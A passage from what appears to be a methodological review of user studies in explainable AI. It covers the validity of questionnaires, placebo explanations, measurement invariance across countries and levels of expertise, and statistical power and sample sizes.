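Their analysis also measures whether people answered an item correctly after seeing the explanation, not how much the explanation helped. An item may be so easy that people get it right whatever they think of the explanation. Across the five methods, however, average ratings and average gains in accuracy correlate at about 0.5 on each dataset. On the income records, LIME had both the highest rating and the largest gain. Five methods are far too few for a firm conclusion, but these averages don't suggest that people prefer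 the explanations that help them least.

Asking whether an explanation shows the model's reasons also differs from asking whether people can predict the model. Schuff and colleagues designed their six-item questionnaire to address this difference. It measures perceived predictability, or how well people feel they can predict a system, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

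The questionnaire worked well in a first study of 200 people. Each person saw one of five fictional classifiers that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Some classifiers were consistent and others partly random, and the number of examples shown also varied between classifiers. Scores differed strongly between classifiers, and the most predictable one averaged about two points more than the most random one on the seven-point scale.

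In the second study, another 200 people saw 20 short restaurant reviews that a simple classifier had labelled positive or negative. The classifier added up a fixed score for each word and made systematic mistakes, such as labelling "I do not like it!" negative but "I don't like it!" positive. Participants then predicted its labels for 20 new reviews and completed the questionnaires.

The study had eight groups of 25 participants. Six groups saw the classifier with no explanation, a heat map of important words or a bar chart of the same information, each with or without a tool for trying out their own sentences. The other two saw no explanations, and their classifiers had random noise added to the word scores.

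| What changed | Felt predictability | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation format | Differed between formats (p = 0.03), with heat maps above bar charts | No significant difference (p = 0.24) |
| Random noise | No significant difference (p = 0.67) | Fell by roughly 15 points with medium noise and 17 with high noise |

Across all 200 people, perceived predictability correlated at only 0.05 with accuracy, but at 0.56 with rated trust. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the questionnaire clearly fails as a measure of how well people can predict the classifier, because it agrees far better with a questionnaire about something else. Schuff and colleagues do not claim that it measures this ability. They define perceived predictability as a feeling, and see the low correlation as a reason to measure both the feeling and accuracy.

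Heat maps scored clearly higher than bar charts on the feeling of predictability, but the results don't show that explanations in general raised it. Heat maps scored about 0.2 points above no explanation, which was not quite significant (p = 0.06), and bar charts scored slightly below no explanation. Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether heat maps raised the feeling or bar charts lowered it.

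The null results are weak evidence too. A comparison of two groups of 25 has only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Combining groups helps, but the estimated effect of heat maps on accuracy still ranges from about −1 to +11 points, so a useful improvement remains possible.

The regression may also understate the effect of random noise, because it compared people with equal scores on other questionnaires. One of these includes some questions about predictability and correlates at 0.86 with the new scale. If noise lowered both scores, comparing people with equal scores on one would hide most of the drop in the other. Comparing unadjusted group averages would avoid this.

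If people really did not notice the noise, it was probably because they understood the restaurant reviews. They could judge each review themselves and feel that they knew what the classifier would do, whereas they had no opinion of their own about the coloured shapes. Schuff and colleagues suggest something similar, and this explanation would also apply to the film-review study.

In one of their regressions, felt predictability predicted accuracy, but in another, accuracy did not predict felt predictability. These results can differ because the regressions hold different scores constant, so the difference does not show that the feeling improves accuracy. Higher trust was also associated with lower accuracy, probably because the classifier was wrong on half of the test reviews. Someone who trusts a classifier expects it to be right, and on this test that expectation led to the wrong prediction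 half the time. With a more accurate classifier, trust could well have been associated with better predictions.

### What if an empty explanation scores just as well?

In a 1978 experiment, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when given no reason. This rose to 94% when the researcher added "because I'm in a rush", and to 93% with "because I have to make copies", which gives no new information.

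*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tried the same idea on an app that recommends meals. Thirty people with a background in IT used the app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad, and it recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations and ten saw placebo explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten learned how the app supposedly used the mother's details and how certain it was.

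| Number out of 10 who... | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Two more people felt they understood the app after empty explanations than after real ones, but that difference is too small to be meaningful in groups this size. Eiband and colleagues report no significance tests. A simple exact test suggests the gap in trust between no explanation and placebo is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.005), but the gap in salads could be (p ≈ 0.09).

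The placebo also had some content. One sentence told people that the recommended meal would give them the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. This praises the recommendation without explaining anything about the algorithm, and some participants who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother.

A placebo group allows researchers to split the effect of an explanation into two parts:

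effect of receiving an explanation = placebo score − score without explanation

effect of its content = score with real explanation − placebo score

In the diet app, receiving an explanation moved seven people out of ten towards trust, and the content moved one more. Without a placebo group, the content would have appeared to account for all eight. The study in which 213 people rated a system with and without explanations had no placebo group. Trust was higher with each of three quite different explanation formats, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.26). This could mean that all three were informative, or that any explanation would have had the same effect.

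Placebo explanations don't always raise ratings. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), online workers practised chess puzzles in which one move attacks two pieces at once or pins a piece in place. An AI agent suggested moves with no explanation, with a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous", or with a useful explanation such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Participants then solved puzzles without the agent.

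| | No explanation | Placebo | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered the survey | 29 | 32 | 35 |
| Average score on test puzzles (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

Satisfaction with the agent did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.85), nor did ratings of how well it explained its moves (p = 0.21). On the test, participants given useful explanations did better than those given placebos (p = 0.024), but not significantly better than those given no explanations. The researchers had removed 44% of the test attempts as incomplete, too long or careless, but the share was almost the same in each group, so the removals probably did not cause the difference.

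Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people were equally satisfied with placebo and useful explanations, but groups of about 30 are too small to show that. Since satisfaction was no higher with explanations than without, the questionnaire may have been insensitive to explanations of any kind. Shymanski and colleagues also suggest that explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. The helpful message could then have raised satisfaction with the agent while the interruption lowered it.

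Earlier placebo studies also gave mixed results. In one that Shymanski and colleagues summarise, placebo explanations raised trust only when people thought they came from a human. In another, they strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, found that fewer people followed the AI when it gave a bogus explanation. Participants had to guess whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and they tended to stick with their own intuition. An explanation gives people something to disagree with, especially on a subject they have opinions about.

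Ratings can separate explanations that look sensible from ones that look odd. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier with explanations that either made sense to humans or did not. Participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy when the explanations made little sense, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. The placebo experiments suggest that ratings are much worse at separating sensible-looking explanations that contain information from those that do not.

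A high rating for highlights in the film-review study might then mean only that people liked getting a reason. That may be useful to someone designing the review site, but it is not evidence that the highlights give any accurate information about the classifier. Plausible highlights that misrepresented the classifier could get the same rating.

### Why do the scores disagree?

One explanation is the attenuation described earlier, in which scores are too unreliable to show a real relationship. This fits Hase and Bansal's ratings well, because they compared one rating of one explanation with one right or wrong answer, and a single answer depends heavily on luck.

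It fits Schuff and colleagues' data less well. If their 20-item prediction test had a reliability of 0.50 and the questionnaire 0.87, the observed correlation of 0.05 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.08. Allowing for sampling error, the true correlation could be just under 0.3, which is still modest for two scores that are supposed to measure the same ability.

People favoured one explanation when predicting the AI and the other when making decisions. Unreliable scores can't explain this difference either, because measurement error doesn't systematically reverse the order of group averages.

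Alternatively, the scores may measure different constructs, each worth measuring. Schuff and colleagues draw a comparison with a study of university teaching, in which students learned more from active lessons than from lectures but felt they had learned less. The feeling was a bad measure of learning, but a teacher would still want to know about it, because students who feel they are learning nothing may stop coming. Similarly, people who feel unable to predict a classifier's outputs may refuse to use it, even if they would do well on a test.

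This is the best interpretation of the gap between trust and decision accuracy. Trusting a system need not lead people to make better decisions with it, and in the meal experiment trust did go with more agreement. It is a less convincing defence of questionnaires on understanding. When researchers report that people found a model easier to understand, most readers will assume that people understood it better. The score does not support that claim if it barely correlates with what people can do, or if a placebo raises it as much as a real explanation.

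A measure of felt predictability still needs to be validated. If the feeling matters in its own right, scores should predict something other than answers to further questionnaires, such as how often people check the classifier's label against the review. Schuff and colleagues' shape experiment is a good start, because scores followed differences that the researchers had built into the classifiers. However, the researchers did not test whether the feeling changes how people use a system.

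The third possibility is that a measure is invalid, which can be true of behavioural measures as well as ratings. In Röber and colleagues' study, participants' price estimates could improve through imitation, and people who trust a classifier will score worse on a prediction test full of its errors. When a rating and a test score disagree, the test score is not necessarily right.

Researchers could separate these explanations better by running the film-review study with a placebo group that sees random highlights, and by measuring both understanding and trust in two ways. If random highlights raised rated understanding as much as real ones, but only real ones improved simulation accuracy, the rating would not measure understanding of the classifier. If neither score changed, researchers would first need to check that both were reliable enough to detect a change.

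## Do scores mean the same thing in different groups of people?

Comparing real highlights with random ones only works if the people who see each kind understand the questions in the same way. The same is true of comparisons between countries, professions or levels of experience with AI. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. They test it in steps because a questionnaire that meets only part of it can still be good enough for some comparisons.

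### What has to be the same?

Tests of invariance use the factor model described earlier, with an intercept added:

rating of the item = intercept + loading × trust + error

The loading is how much the rating rises when trust rises by one point. The intercept reflects how readily people agree with the item at a given level of trust. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) gives a classic example from research on childhood depression, the statement "the child cries easily". Small children cry easily whether or not they are depressed, so agreement is a stronger sign of depression in a 19-year-old man than in a six-year-old girl.

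Researchers distinguish three main levels of invariance, which *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of messages that encourage people to save water and energy, defines as follows:

| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The structure of the construct, but no scores |
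| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly trust is related to other things, such as reliance |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average trust |

To find out which level a questionnaire reaches, researchers fit the same factor model to all the groups at once. They first let the loadings and intercepts differ between groups, then force the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts too. If the fit gets clearly worse at either step, the groups differ in the parameters that were just made equal. Under a common rule, the CFI may fall by at most 0.01 and the RMSEA may rise by at most 0.015 per step.

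Meredith's stricter formal definition, from 1993, requires that people at the same level of the construct have the same distribution of answers in every group, including measurement error. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) uses this definition to argue that a personality test written for people does not measure the same thing in a language model.

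### How can equal trust give different averages?

Suppose film students and software engineers trust the film-review classifier equally, at 4 on a seven-point scale, and every item has a loading of 1. The engineers think "The classifier provides security" is about hackers, so they rate it 1.2 points lower than the students do.

| Item | Students' average | Engineers' average |
|---|---|---|
| "I can trust the classifier" | 4.0 | 4.0 |
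| "The classifier is reliable" | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| "I am confident in the classifier" | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| "The classifier provides security" | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Trust score | 4.0 | 3.7 |

If trust scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the gap is a standardized mean difference of 0.3. A study with 175 people per group would have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference in trust where none exists, and a study with 500 per group would almost certainly find one.

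An invariance test can catch this problem because three items agree and one does not. The researchers could then let the odd item's intercept differ between groups and compare the groups using the other three items, which psychologists call partial scalar invariance. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) did this when comparing answers about three uses of AI, one of which was granting loans. Forcing all the intercepts to be equal made the fit significantly worse (p = 0.008), but after one item's intercept was freed, the fit was no longer significantly worse (p = 0.094).

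If the engineers had instead rated all four items 0.3 points lower out of professional caution, the test would not have detected a problem, because a uniform drop in ratings looks the same as lower trust.

### Do trust scales work alike across groups?

Trust scales seem to work similarly for men and women in the same country, but much less so for people in different countries. The largest test so far is in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which developed a 22-item scale on 1,546 people in China and the United States and tested it on another 1,426. The scale covers trust in the AI's competence, emotional trust, trust in its good intentions, and perceived risk.

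Invariance held at every level between men and women, who did not differ significantly in trust. Between China and the United States, the structure and loadings were invariant, but the intercepts were only partly invariant, so the team had to let them differ for the items that worked differently in the two countries.

Researchers therefore can't treat a gap between the raw Chinese and American averages as a gap in trust, or use a single cut-off for "high trust" in both countries. They can still test whether trust is equally strongly associated with frequent use in each country, because that comparison needs only equal loadings. They can also compare average trust using a model that allows for the deviating items, provided that the remaining items are comparable. Sun, Liu and colleagues write that the tests "confirmed the scale's applicability" across nationalities, but this claim is too strong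 for comparisons of raw averages.

It isn't clear that culture caused the difference. The Chinese participants came from a different survey panel, and in the second sample they were on average ten years younger than the Americans and more likely to be women. The team also translated the items, and an awkward translation could change an item's intercept even if people in both countries thought about AI in the same way.

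*Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale* (2025) reports less encouraging results from Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia and Mongolia. In each country, between 107 and 133 people watched a video about police use of facial recognition and then completed the questionnaire in English or a local language. For example, in Estonia perceived risk explained 84% of the variation in answers to one item about risk, but in Mongolia it explained none.

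After removing this item and another weak one, the researchers tested whether the items combined into scores in the same way in each pair of countries. Only three of the ten pairs passed on all five parts of the questionnaire: Singapore and Brazil, Singapore and Estonia, and Mongolia and Malaysia. With five tests per pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would fail by chance even if there were no real differences, but seven pairs failed. The three pairs that passed may not be comparable either, because tests on samples of this size can easily miss a difference.

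Translation can also change which items a questionnaire contains. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (Attanasio and Mortezapour, 2025) adapted a ten-item scale for the quality of explanations and removed one item that did not meet its standard for content validity, so the Italian total covers nine items instead of ten. *GAAIS-J*, which adapted a questionnaire on attitudes to AI into Japanese, found the same two factors as in the original but left invariance tests for later. Finding the same factors in a separate analysis is evidence of configural invariance at most.

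Even the structure of trust may change as people gain experience. Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, needed two dimensions to describe trust in products people had not yet used, but three for products they had used. The products also differed, so experience may not be the reason. If it is, a change in trust scores from before to after use would be hard to interpret.

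Other scales have passed tests within a narrower population. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* (Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues) reports invariance between men and women among 752 British users of language models. *Measurement Equivalence of the System Trustworthiness Scale Across Tasks* found that another scale worked alike in two tasks. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) reports scalar invariance for self-reported reliance between men and women, and between students of science and technology and other students. The comparison by field of study is the closest of these to a test across expertise, although a chemistry student may know no more about AI than a history student.

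Recent evidence on the widely used scale by Jian and colleagues comes mostly from Americans. Scharowski and colleagues, who tested only Americans, compared statistics for each item across their four videos and saw no substantial differences, but did not report a formal invariance test. McGrath and colleagues also recruited Americans for their first two studies. Cui and colleagues cite a study in which a Chinese version had properties similar to the original's, which is reassuring but does not show that average scores on the two versions are comparable.

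### Can an explanation change how people read the questions?

A participant who has seen only the classifier's labels might take "I understand how this classifier works" to mean that she knows it sorts reviews into positive and negative, and answer 6. After seeing that "slow" was among the most influential words in a positive review, she might realise that there is a mechanism she can't explain, and answer 4, even though she now knows more about the classifier.

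A problem like this is more serious than a difference between countries because it affects the main comparison in the experiment. Random assignment ensures that people with and without explanations are alike on average at the start, but the two groups may read the questions differently once one of them has seen explanations.

*Measurement Invariance*, a teaching page on research methods, distinguishes a "construct shift", a change in the property being measured, from an "item shift", a change only in how people answer a particular item. For example, after seeing environmental advertising, people may agree more readily that they always choose the most eco-friendly product because it now sounds like the proper answer, even if they are no more likely to buy it. Similarly, highlights could make people agree more readily that a classifier is "transparent" without making them trust it more.

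*Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) describes how to test for such changes. Researchers fit one model in which the treatment can shift only the average of the construct, and another in which the loadings and error variances can also differ between the treatment and control groups. If the second model fits clearly better, the treatment has probably changed how the questions measure the construct.

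An experiment outside AI shows that this can happen. *Multigroup Confirmatory Factor Analysis results*, an appendix to a study of authoritarianism, compares people who answered the same items about a "child", a "boy" or a "girl". The loadings differed between the versions in all three surveys. But the experiment changed the questions themselves, which is a more direct intervention than showing people highlights before they answer.

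Researchers seem rarely, if ever, to have tested whether questionnaire scores mean the same thing for people who saw AI explanations and people who didn't. They could do this with data from existing studies that used a questionnaire with several items and had enough people in each condition. The test can't detect whether an explanation makes people equally stricter on every item, so researchers also need a measure such as simulation accuracy.

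Researchers cannot use some questionnaires to compare people who received an explanation with people who did not. Hoffman and colleagues intended their satisfaction scale for people who have already received one or more explanations. Participants in an AI-only condition cannot say whether "this explanation" is detailed enough, and rewording the item to ask about the system changes what it measures. A placebo group avoids this problem because its members have an explanation to rate.

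Explanations may also affect some items more than others. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) examines this problem for drugs and depression questionnaires. In its simulations, ignoring such differences made standard errors as much as 50% too small. Like the film reviews discussed earlier, the items are a sample, so a gain that comes mostly from one item might disappear with a different selection.

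### Do people in different countries want different explanations?

Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 206 user studies published between January 2012 and July 2022. Only 13 showed any awareness that culture might affect how people respond to explanations, and 99 did not say where their participants came from. These are the figures for the other 107:

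| Participants | Studies |
|---|---|
| Only from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries | 87 |
| Only from other countries | 9 |
| From both | 11 |

Participants came from the United States in 53 of these studies, the United Kingdom in 13, Germany in 12, China in five and India in four. In 82 studies, all the participants came from a single country or region, but most of the 107 papers stated their conclusions as if they applied to people in general.

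Peters and Carman say this might matter because, in psychological experiments, people in countries such as the United States tended to explain behaviour by a person's beliefs, attitudes or character, while people in countries such as India, Korea and China more often referred to social roles, rules or circumstances. The first kind of explanation might be that a nurse helps a patient because she is kind, and the second that she helps because it is her job. Almost 89% of the 206 studies tested explanations that refer to a model's internal workings, and none compared how people respond to the two kinds.

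For example, one study used a learning app that told students, "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!" Peters and Carman suggest telling students instead that the exercise matched the level of most users at the same stage. They also cite research that found Malaysian participants preferred more detailed explanations than Americans did when a situation was ambiguous. If that preference also applies to AI explanations, the best number of words to highlight in an explanation could differ between the two countries.

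Peters and Carman's review is good evidence that researchers have mostly ignored culture, but only weak evidence that culture changes the results. The psychological studies it draws on were mostly about explaining human behaviour, and an AI explanation that highlights words in a film review is arguably closer to citing circumstances than beliefs. Peters and Carman acknowledge that no study in their sample had tested the idea on AI explanations. They also searched only for papers in English, used countries as a stand-in for culture, and stopped in 2022.

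If Malaysian participants rated short explanations lower than Americans did, they might dislike short explanations, or they might use the rating scale differently. A more informative experiment would randomly assign people in each country to short or long explanations, then compare the countries on how much higher participants rated the long ones.

### Do laypeople and experts respond differently?

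Experts can differ from laypeople in several ways that are easy to confuse. A film editor knows more than a student about reviews, and a software engineer knows more about classifiers, so either could do better on a simulation test, but for different reasons. A doctor and a layperson who see the same weighted list of blood values have not really received the same explanation, because only the doctor knows what the values mean.

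Comparisons of experienced and inexperienced people have had mixed results. In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues on guessing what activates a neuron, people who had worked with this kind of neural network did no better than laypeople. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which previous experience affected people's understanding of explanations and the format they preferred, and another in which experience with AI made no difference to how they used an explainable system.

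Their own experiment is evidence that differences between users may matter little. They recruited 149 people aged 18 to 67 from mainly English-speaking countries. Each person had 20 minutes to check comments that a classifier had labelled toxic or non-toxic. LIME highlighted the ten most important words in each comment, and participants could correct the labels and word weights. Participants then rated their trust and understanding, and answered 12 questions that tested their actual understanding.

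| Characteristic | Engagement | Trust | Rated understanding | Tested understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | No clear effect | No clear effect | Unclear | Lower in older people |
| Gender | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Experience with AI | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Openness to new ideas | No clear effect | Unclear | No clear effect | Lower in more open people |

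The other four personality traits made no clear difference to any outcome. On average, someone 20 years older scored a little over one point lower on the 15-point test. Age and personality together explained about 11% of the variation in test scores. Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be much more alike than different, and they question whether tailoring explanations to fine details of personality is worthwhile.

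That seems reasonable for lay users of a simple text classifier, but the study provides almost no evidence about experts. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated their experience with AI at 3.15 on average, and nobody rated themselves above 6. Even within this range, the estimate is imprecise, since a three-point difference in experience could go with a test score anywhere from about 1.8 points lower to 1.0 points higher.

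The personality results are also less certain than they appear. The questionnaire had only ten items for five traits, so unreliable scores could have hidden real relationships. The finding on openness (p = 0.026) could easily be due to chance, given how many relationships the team tested. The age effect is much stronger statistically, but its meaning is uncertain because the test also covered the user interface, including how to add words and adjust weights. Older participants may have understood the classifier as well as younger ones but found the software less familiar.

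The study also had no group without explanations, so it can show that older people got lower scores after using the system, but not that explanations helped them less.

### Does the measure differ, or does the explanation?

Whether a questionnaire works alike in two groups and whether an explanation helps them equally are separate questions. Suppose that highlights raise true trust from 4 to 5 among both students and engineers, so the explanation has exactly the same effect in each group. The engineers' ratings could still look quite different:

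| What is different about the engineers | Students' ratings | Engineers' ratings | What a researcher might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 → 5.0 | 4.0 → 5.0 | |
| They always rate the security item 1.2 points lower | 4.0 → 5.0 | 3.7 → 4.7 | Engineers trust the classifier less |
| Their loadings are 0.6 instead of 1 | 4.0 → 5.0 | 4.0 → 4.6 | Highlights work less well for engineers |
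| They rate the security item 1.2 points lower only after seeing highlights | 4.0 → 5.0 | 4.0 → 4.7 | Highlights work less well for engineers |

In the second row, the average ratings are misleading but the gains are correct. The lower intercept reduces the engineers' ratings equally with and without highlights, so it cancels out when the researcher subtracts one from the other. Comparing gains therefore requires equal loadings but not equal intercepts, as long as the explanation does not change how people read the questions. The evidence from Sun, Liu and colleagues suggests that researchers could use their scale to test whether explanations raise trust more in China than in the United States, but not to compare the two countries' raw averages.

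Gains can also be misleading if an explanation affects some items more than others. The simulations for depression questionnaires produced significantly biased estimates of who benefits most when the size of the effect on each item depended on how readily people agreed with it.

The same distinction applies to simulation tests. If the film reviews contain a lot of American slang, Estonian participants may predict fewer labels correctly than Americans, with or without highlights. Comparing the two groups' gains from highlights would remove much of this disadvantage. But if the highlights often fall on slang words that the Estonians don't know, the highlights are less useful to them, and a smaller gain would be a correct result.

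## Are the samples large enough?

A study that compares how much highlights help Estonians and Americans needs about four times as many participants as a study that only tests whether highlights help, if the difference between the two groups is as large as the overall effect. Many user studies of explanations are too small even to test whether the explanations help.

### How many people does a comparison need?

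With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the SMD is about √(2 ÷ n). The usual test calls a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, so a true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would be significant only half the time. For an 80% chance, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. If d is the true SMD, this gives:

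n per group = 2 × (2.80 ÷ d)²

The third column below assumes that participants' accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, as in the earlier example of a 16-item test.

| True effect (d) | People per group | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 3.0 |
| 0.09 | about 1,940 | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 | 0.8 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to explanations. In a meta-analysis by Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, adding explanations to AI advice had a pooled effect of 0.09 on people's decisions, and 0.05 in the studies with a low risk of bias. A study with 63 people per group has only about an 8% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09.

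Some tasks and explanations will have larger effects than this average, so the required sample can vary enormously between studies. In *OpenHEXAI*, Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024) ran the same experiment with two datasets. People judged either whether borrowers were good credit risks or whether released prisoners would reoffend. For each dataset, one group had no AI, one saw only the AI's predictions, and four saw the predictions with a different explanation for each group. From the results, Ma and colleagues calculated that detecting differences in accuracy between the six groups would take 154 participants with the credit data and 22,395 with the prisoner data.

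They attribute this to noisier results on the second dataset, but they report standard errors of about two points on both. The datasets differed far more in the spread of their group averages, which ranged from 50% to 76% on the credit data but only from 53% to 58% on the prisoner data. We also learn little about explanations in particular from the figure of 154, because one of the groups had no AI.

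### What could Hase and Bansal have detected?

The same calculation can start from a published confidence interval. In Hase and Bansal's simulation tests, most of the 95% intervals for the gains extend about 9 points or slightly more on either side of the estimate. Dividing 9 by 1.96 gives a standard error of about 4.6 points, and multiplying that by 2.80 gives about 13 points, the smallest true gain that such a comparison would detect 80% of the time. For the widest interval in their tables, the smallest detectable gain is 19 points.

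These gains are large, given that people started at 63% to 71% accuracy. An explanation method that really raised accuracy by five points, an improvement many users would welcome, would have had only about a one-in-five chance of producing a significant result.

The two significant results out of 20, for LIME on the income records (p = 0.014) and the prototype method on the counterfactual test (p = 0.032), are less convincing than they look. If no method had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be:

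1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025, and neither result meets it. Hase and Bansal published uncorrected p-values, so this conclusion comes from applying the correction to their tables afterwards.

Correcting for 20 comparisons is stricter than necessary. Hase and Bansal's two main tables regroup the same responses, so the comparisons overlap. But a looser correction would hardly change the result. Counting only the ten comparisons in one table gives a threshold of 0.005, and counting only the five methods on one dataset gives 0.01. LIME's result would remain significant after correcting for at most three comparisons, and the prototype method's would not remain significant after correcting for two.

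Correcting for multiple outcomes requires a larger sample. If the film-review study tested all five of its outcomes at a threshold of 0.01, it would need about 94 people per group instead of 63 to detect an effect of 0.5 on any one of them. Researchers can avoid this increase by choosing one main outcome before they collect data.

### Are 2,000 answers as good as 2,000 people?

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses, but from only 29 people. The researchers aimed for at least three full tests of each method on each dataset, so LIME's gain on the income records is based on 179 responses from a few of those people.

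Answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, so each new answer from that person adds less information than an answer from someone new. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures the resemblance. It is the share of the variation in single answers that comes from stable differences between people. If each person gives m answers, then:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of answers = total number of answers ÷ design effect

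In the earlier example with an average accuracy of 70%, the variance between people was 0.01 and the total variance of a single answer was 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, so ρ is about 0.048. Here are four ways to collect 2,000 answers:

| People | Answers per person | Design effect | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 10.5 | 191 |
| 50 | 40 | 2.9 | 700 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.4 | 1,400 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 2,000 |

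The ten people in the first row can never provide more information than about 210 independent answers would, however many reviews they label. A researcher who compared two such groups of ten and treated every answer as independent would find a significant difference about 54% of the time when there was none. Ratings from the same person can be even more strongly correlated, because some people rate everything highly. With ρ at 0.5, 200 ratings from each of ten people would be equivalent to about 20 independent ratings.

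More answers per person still help. If highlights raised accuracy by 1.4 points, giving everyone 64 reviews instead of 16 would reduce the number of people needed per group from about 1,940 to about 1,130.

Researchers handle this problem differently when planning a study. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) calculated that it needed 246 answers for each type of decision, then divided by three because each participant would give three answers. Dividing by three is correct only if a person's answers are uncorrelated. If the correlation (ρ) were 0.3, the 246 answers would provide only as much information as about 154 independent ones.

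*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) took the opposite approach. Its 34 participants each chose between pairs of responses several times, but the power analysis counted each person only once. This is cautious, because several answers from one person provide at least as much information as one answer. By that count, 34 people were enough to detect a preference of about 74%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The observed preference was 62%, which would take about 130 people to detect reliably, and the researchers sensibly treat it as descriptive.

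The most flexible way to choose a sample size is to simulate the whole study many times, including differences between people, and count how often the planned test finds the effect. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) did this using a pilot study of 57 people and chose a sample of 300. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), which examined human ratings in language research, warns that treating all raters as identical might overestimate power. It concludes that typical rating studies are too small to detect small effects and recommends more raters per item.

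### Why do small studies exaggerate?

A significant result from a small study usually overstates the effect, because only an overestimate would have been large enough to be significant. With 63 people per group, an observed SMD has to be at least 0.35 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.09, every significant estimate is therefore almost four times the true effect or more.

| True effect, with 63 people per group | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration |
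|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.56 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.45 | 2.2 times |
| 0.09 | 8% | 0.43 | 4.7 times |

The average significant estimate is nearly the same in the last two rows, although the true effect in one is more than twice that in the other. When power is this low, the size of a significant estimate mostly reflects the size of the study. In the last row, about one in 12 significant results would wrongly suggest that explanations do harm.

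LIME's gain of 11.25 points could easily be an overestimate. Its standard error is about 4.5 points, so only an estimate of nearly 9 points or more would have been statistically significant. If LIME's true gain were only 4 points, the significant estimates would still average about 11.

Hase and Bansal published all 20 results, so they did not cause this problem. Across both datasets, LIME's average gain was about 6 points. Readers can exaggerate the effect as easily as researchers or journals can, by picking out the significant results. Because of this exaggeration, a researcher who plans a follow-up study around LIME's 11-point gain will probably recruit too few people.

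### How do researchers choose their sample sizes?

Most researchers who test explanations do not say how they chose their sample size. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) examined 220 user studies published between January 2012 and July 2022.

| What they found | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given for the sample size | 194 of 220 | 88.2% |
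| No power analysis (quantitative studies only) | 111 of 126 | 88.1% |
| Conclusions that went beyond the population studied | 150 of 220 | 68.2% |

The first figure is striking because Peters and Carman accepted almost any reason for a sample size, including a limited budget or the size of earlier studies. Describing the research as preliminary or exploratory might have excused the lack of a reason, but only 11 of the 220 papers did so.

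The third figure depends on a strict rule under which a paper counted as generalising if it made even one broad claim about its results, such as "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations", even if it was more careful elsewhere. Peters and Carman suggest writing "participants preferred" instead. Some of the 150 papers may therefore have been counted mainly because they used the present tense. But 127 of them gave no reason for their sample size, so readers had little basis for judging whether the broad claims were justified.

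Peters and Carman also report no evidence that quantitative papers with broader conclusions had larger samples (p = 0.061), but this only weakly supports their argument. When they excluded papers that had not been peer-reviewed, the correlation rose only from 0.17 to 0.21 but became significant (p = 0.027). More likely, papers with broader conclusions had slightly larger samples, though not by enough to justify those conclusions.

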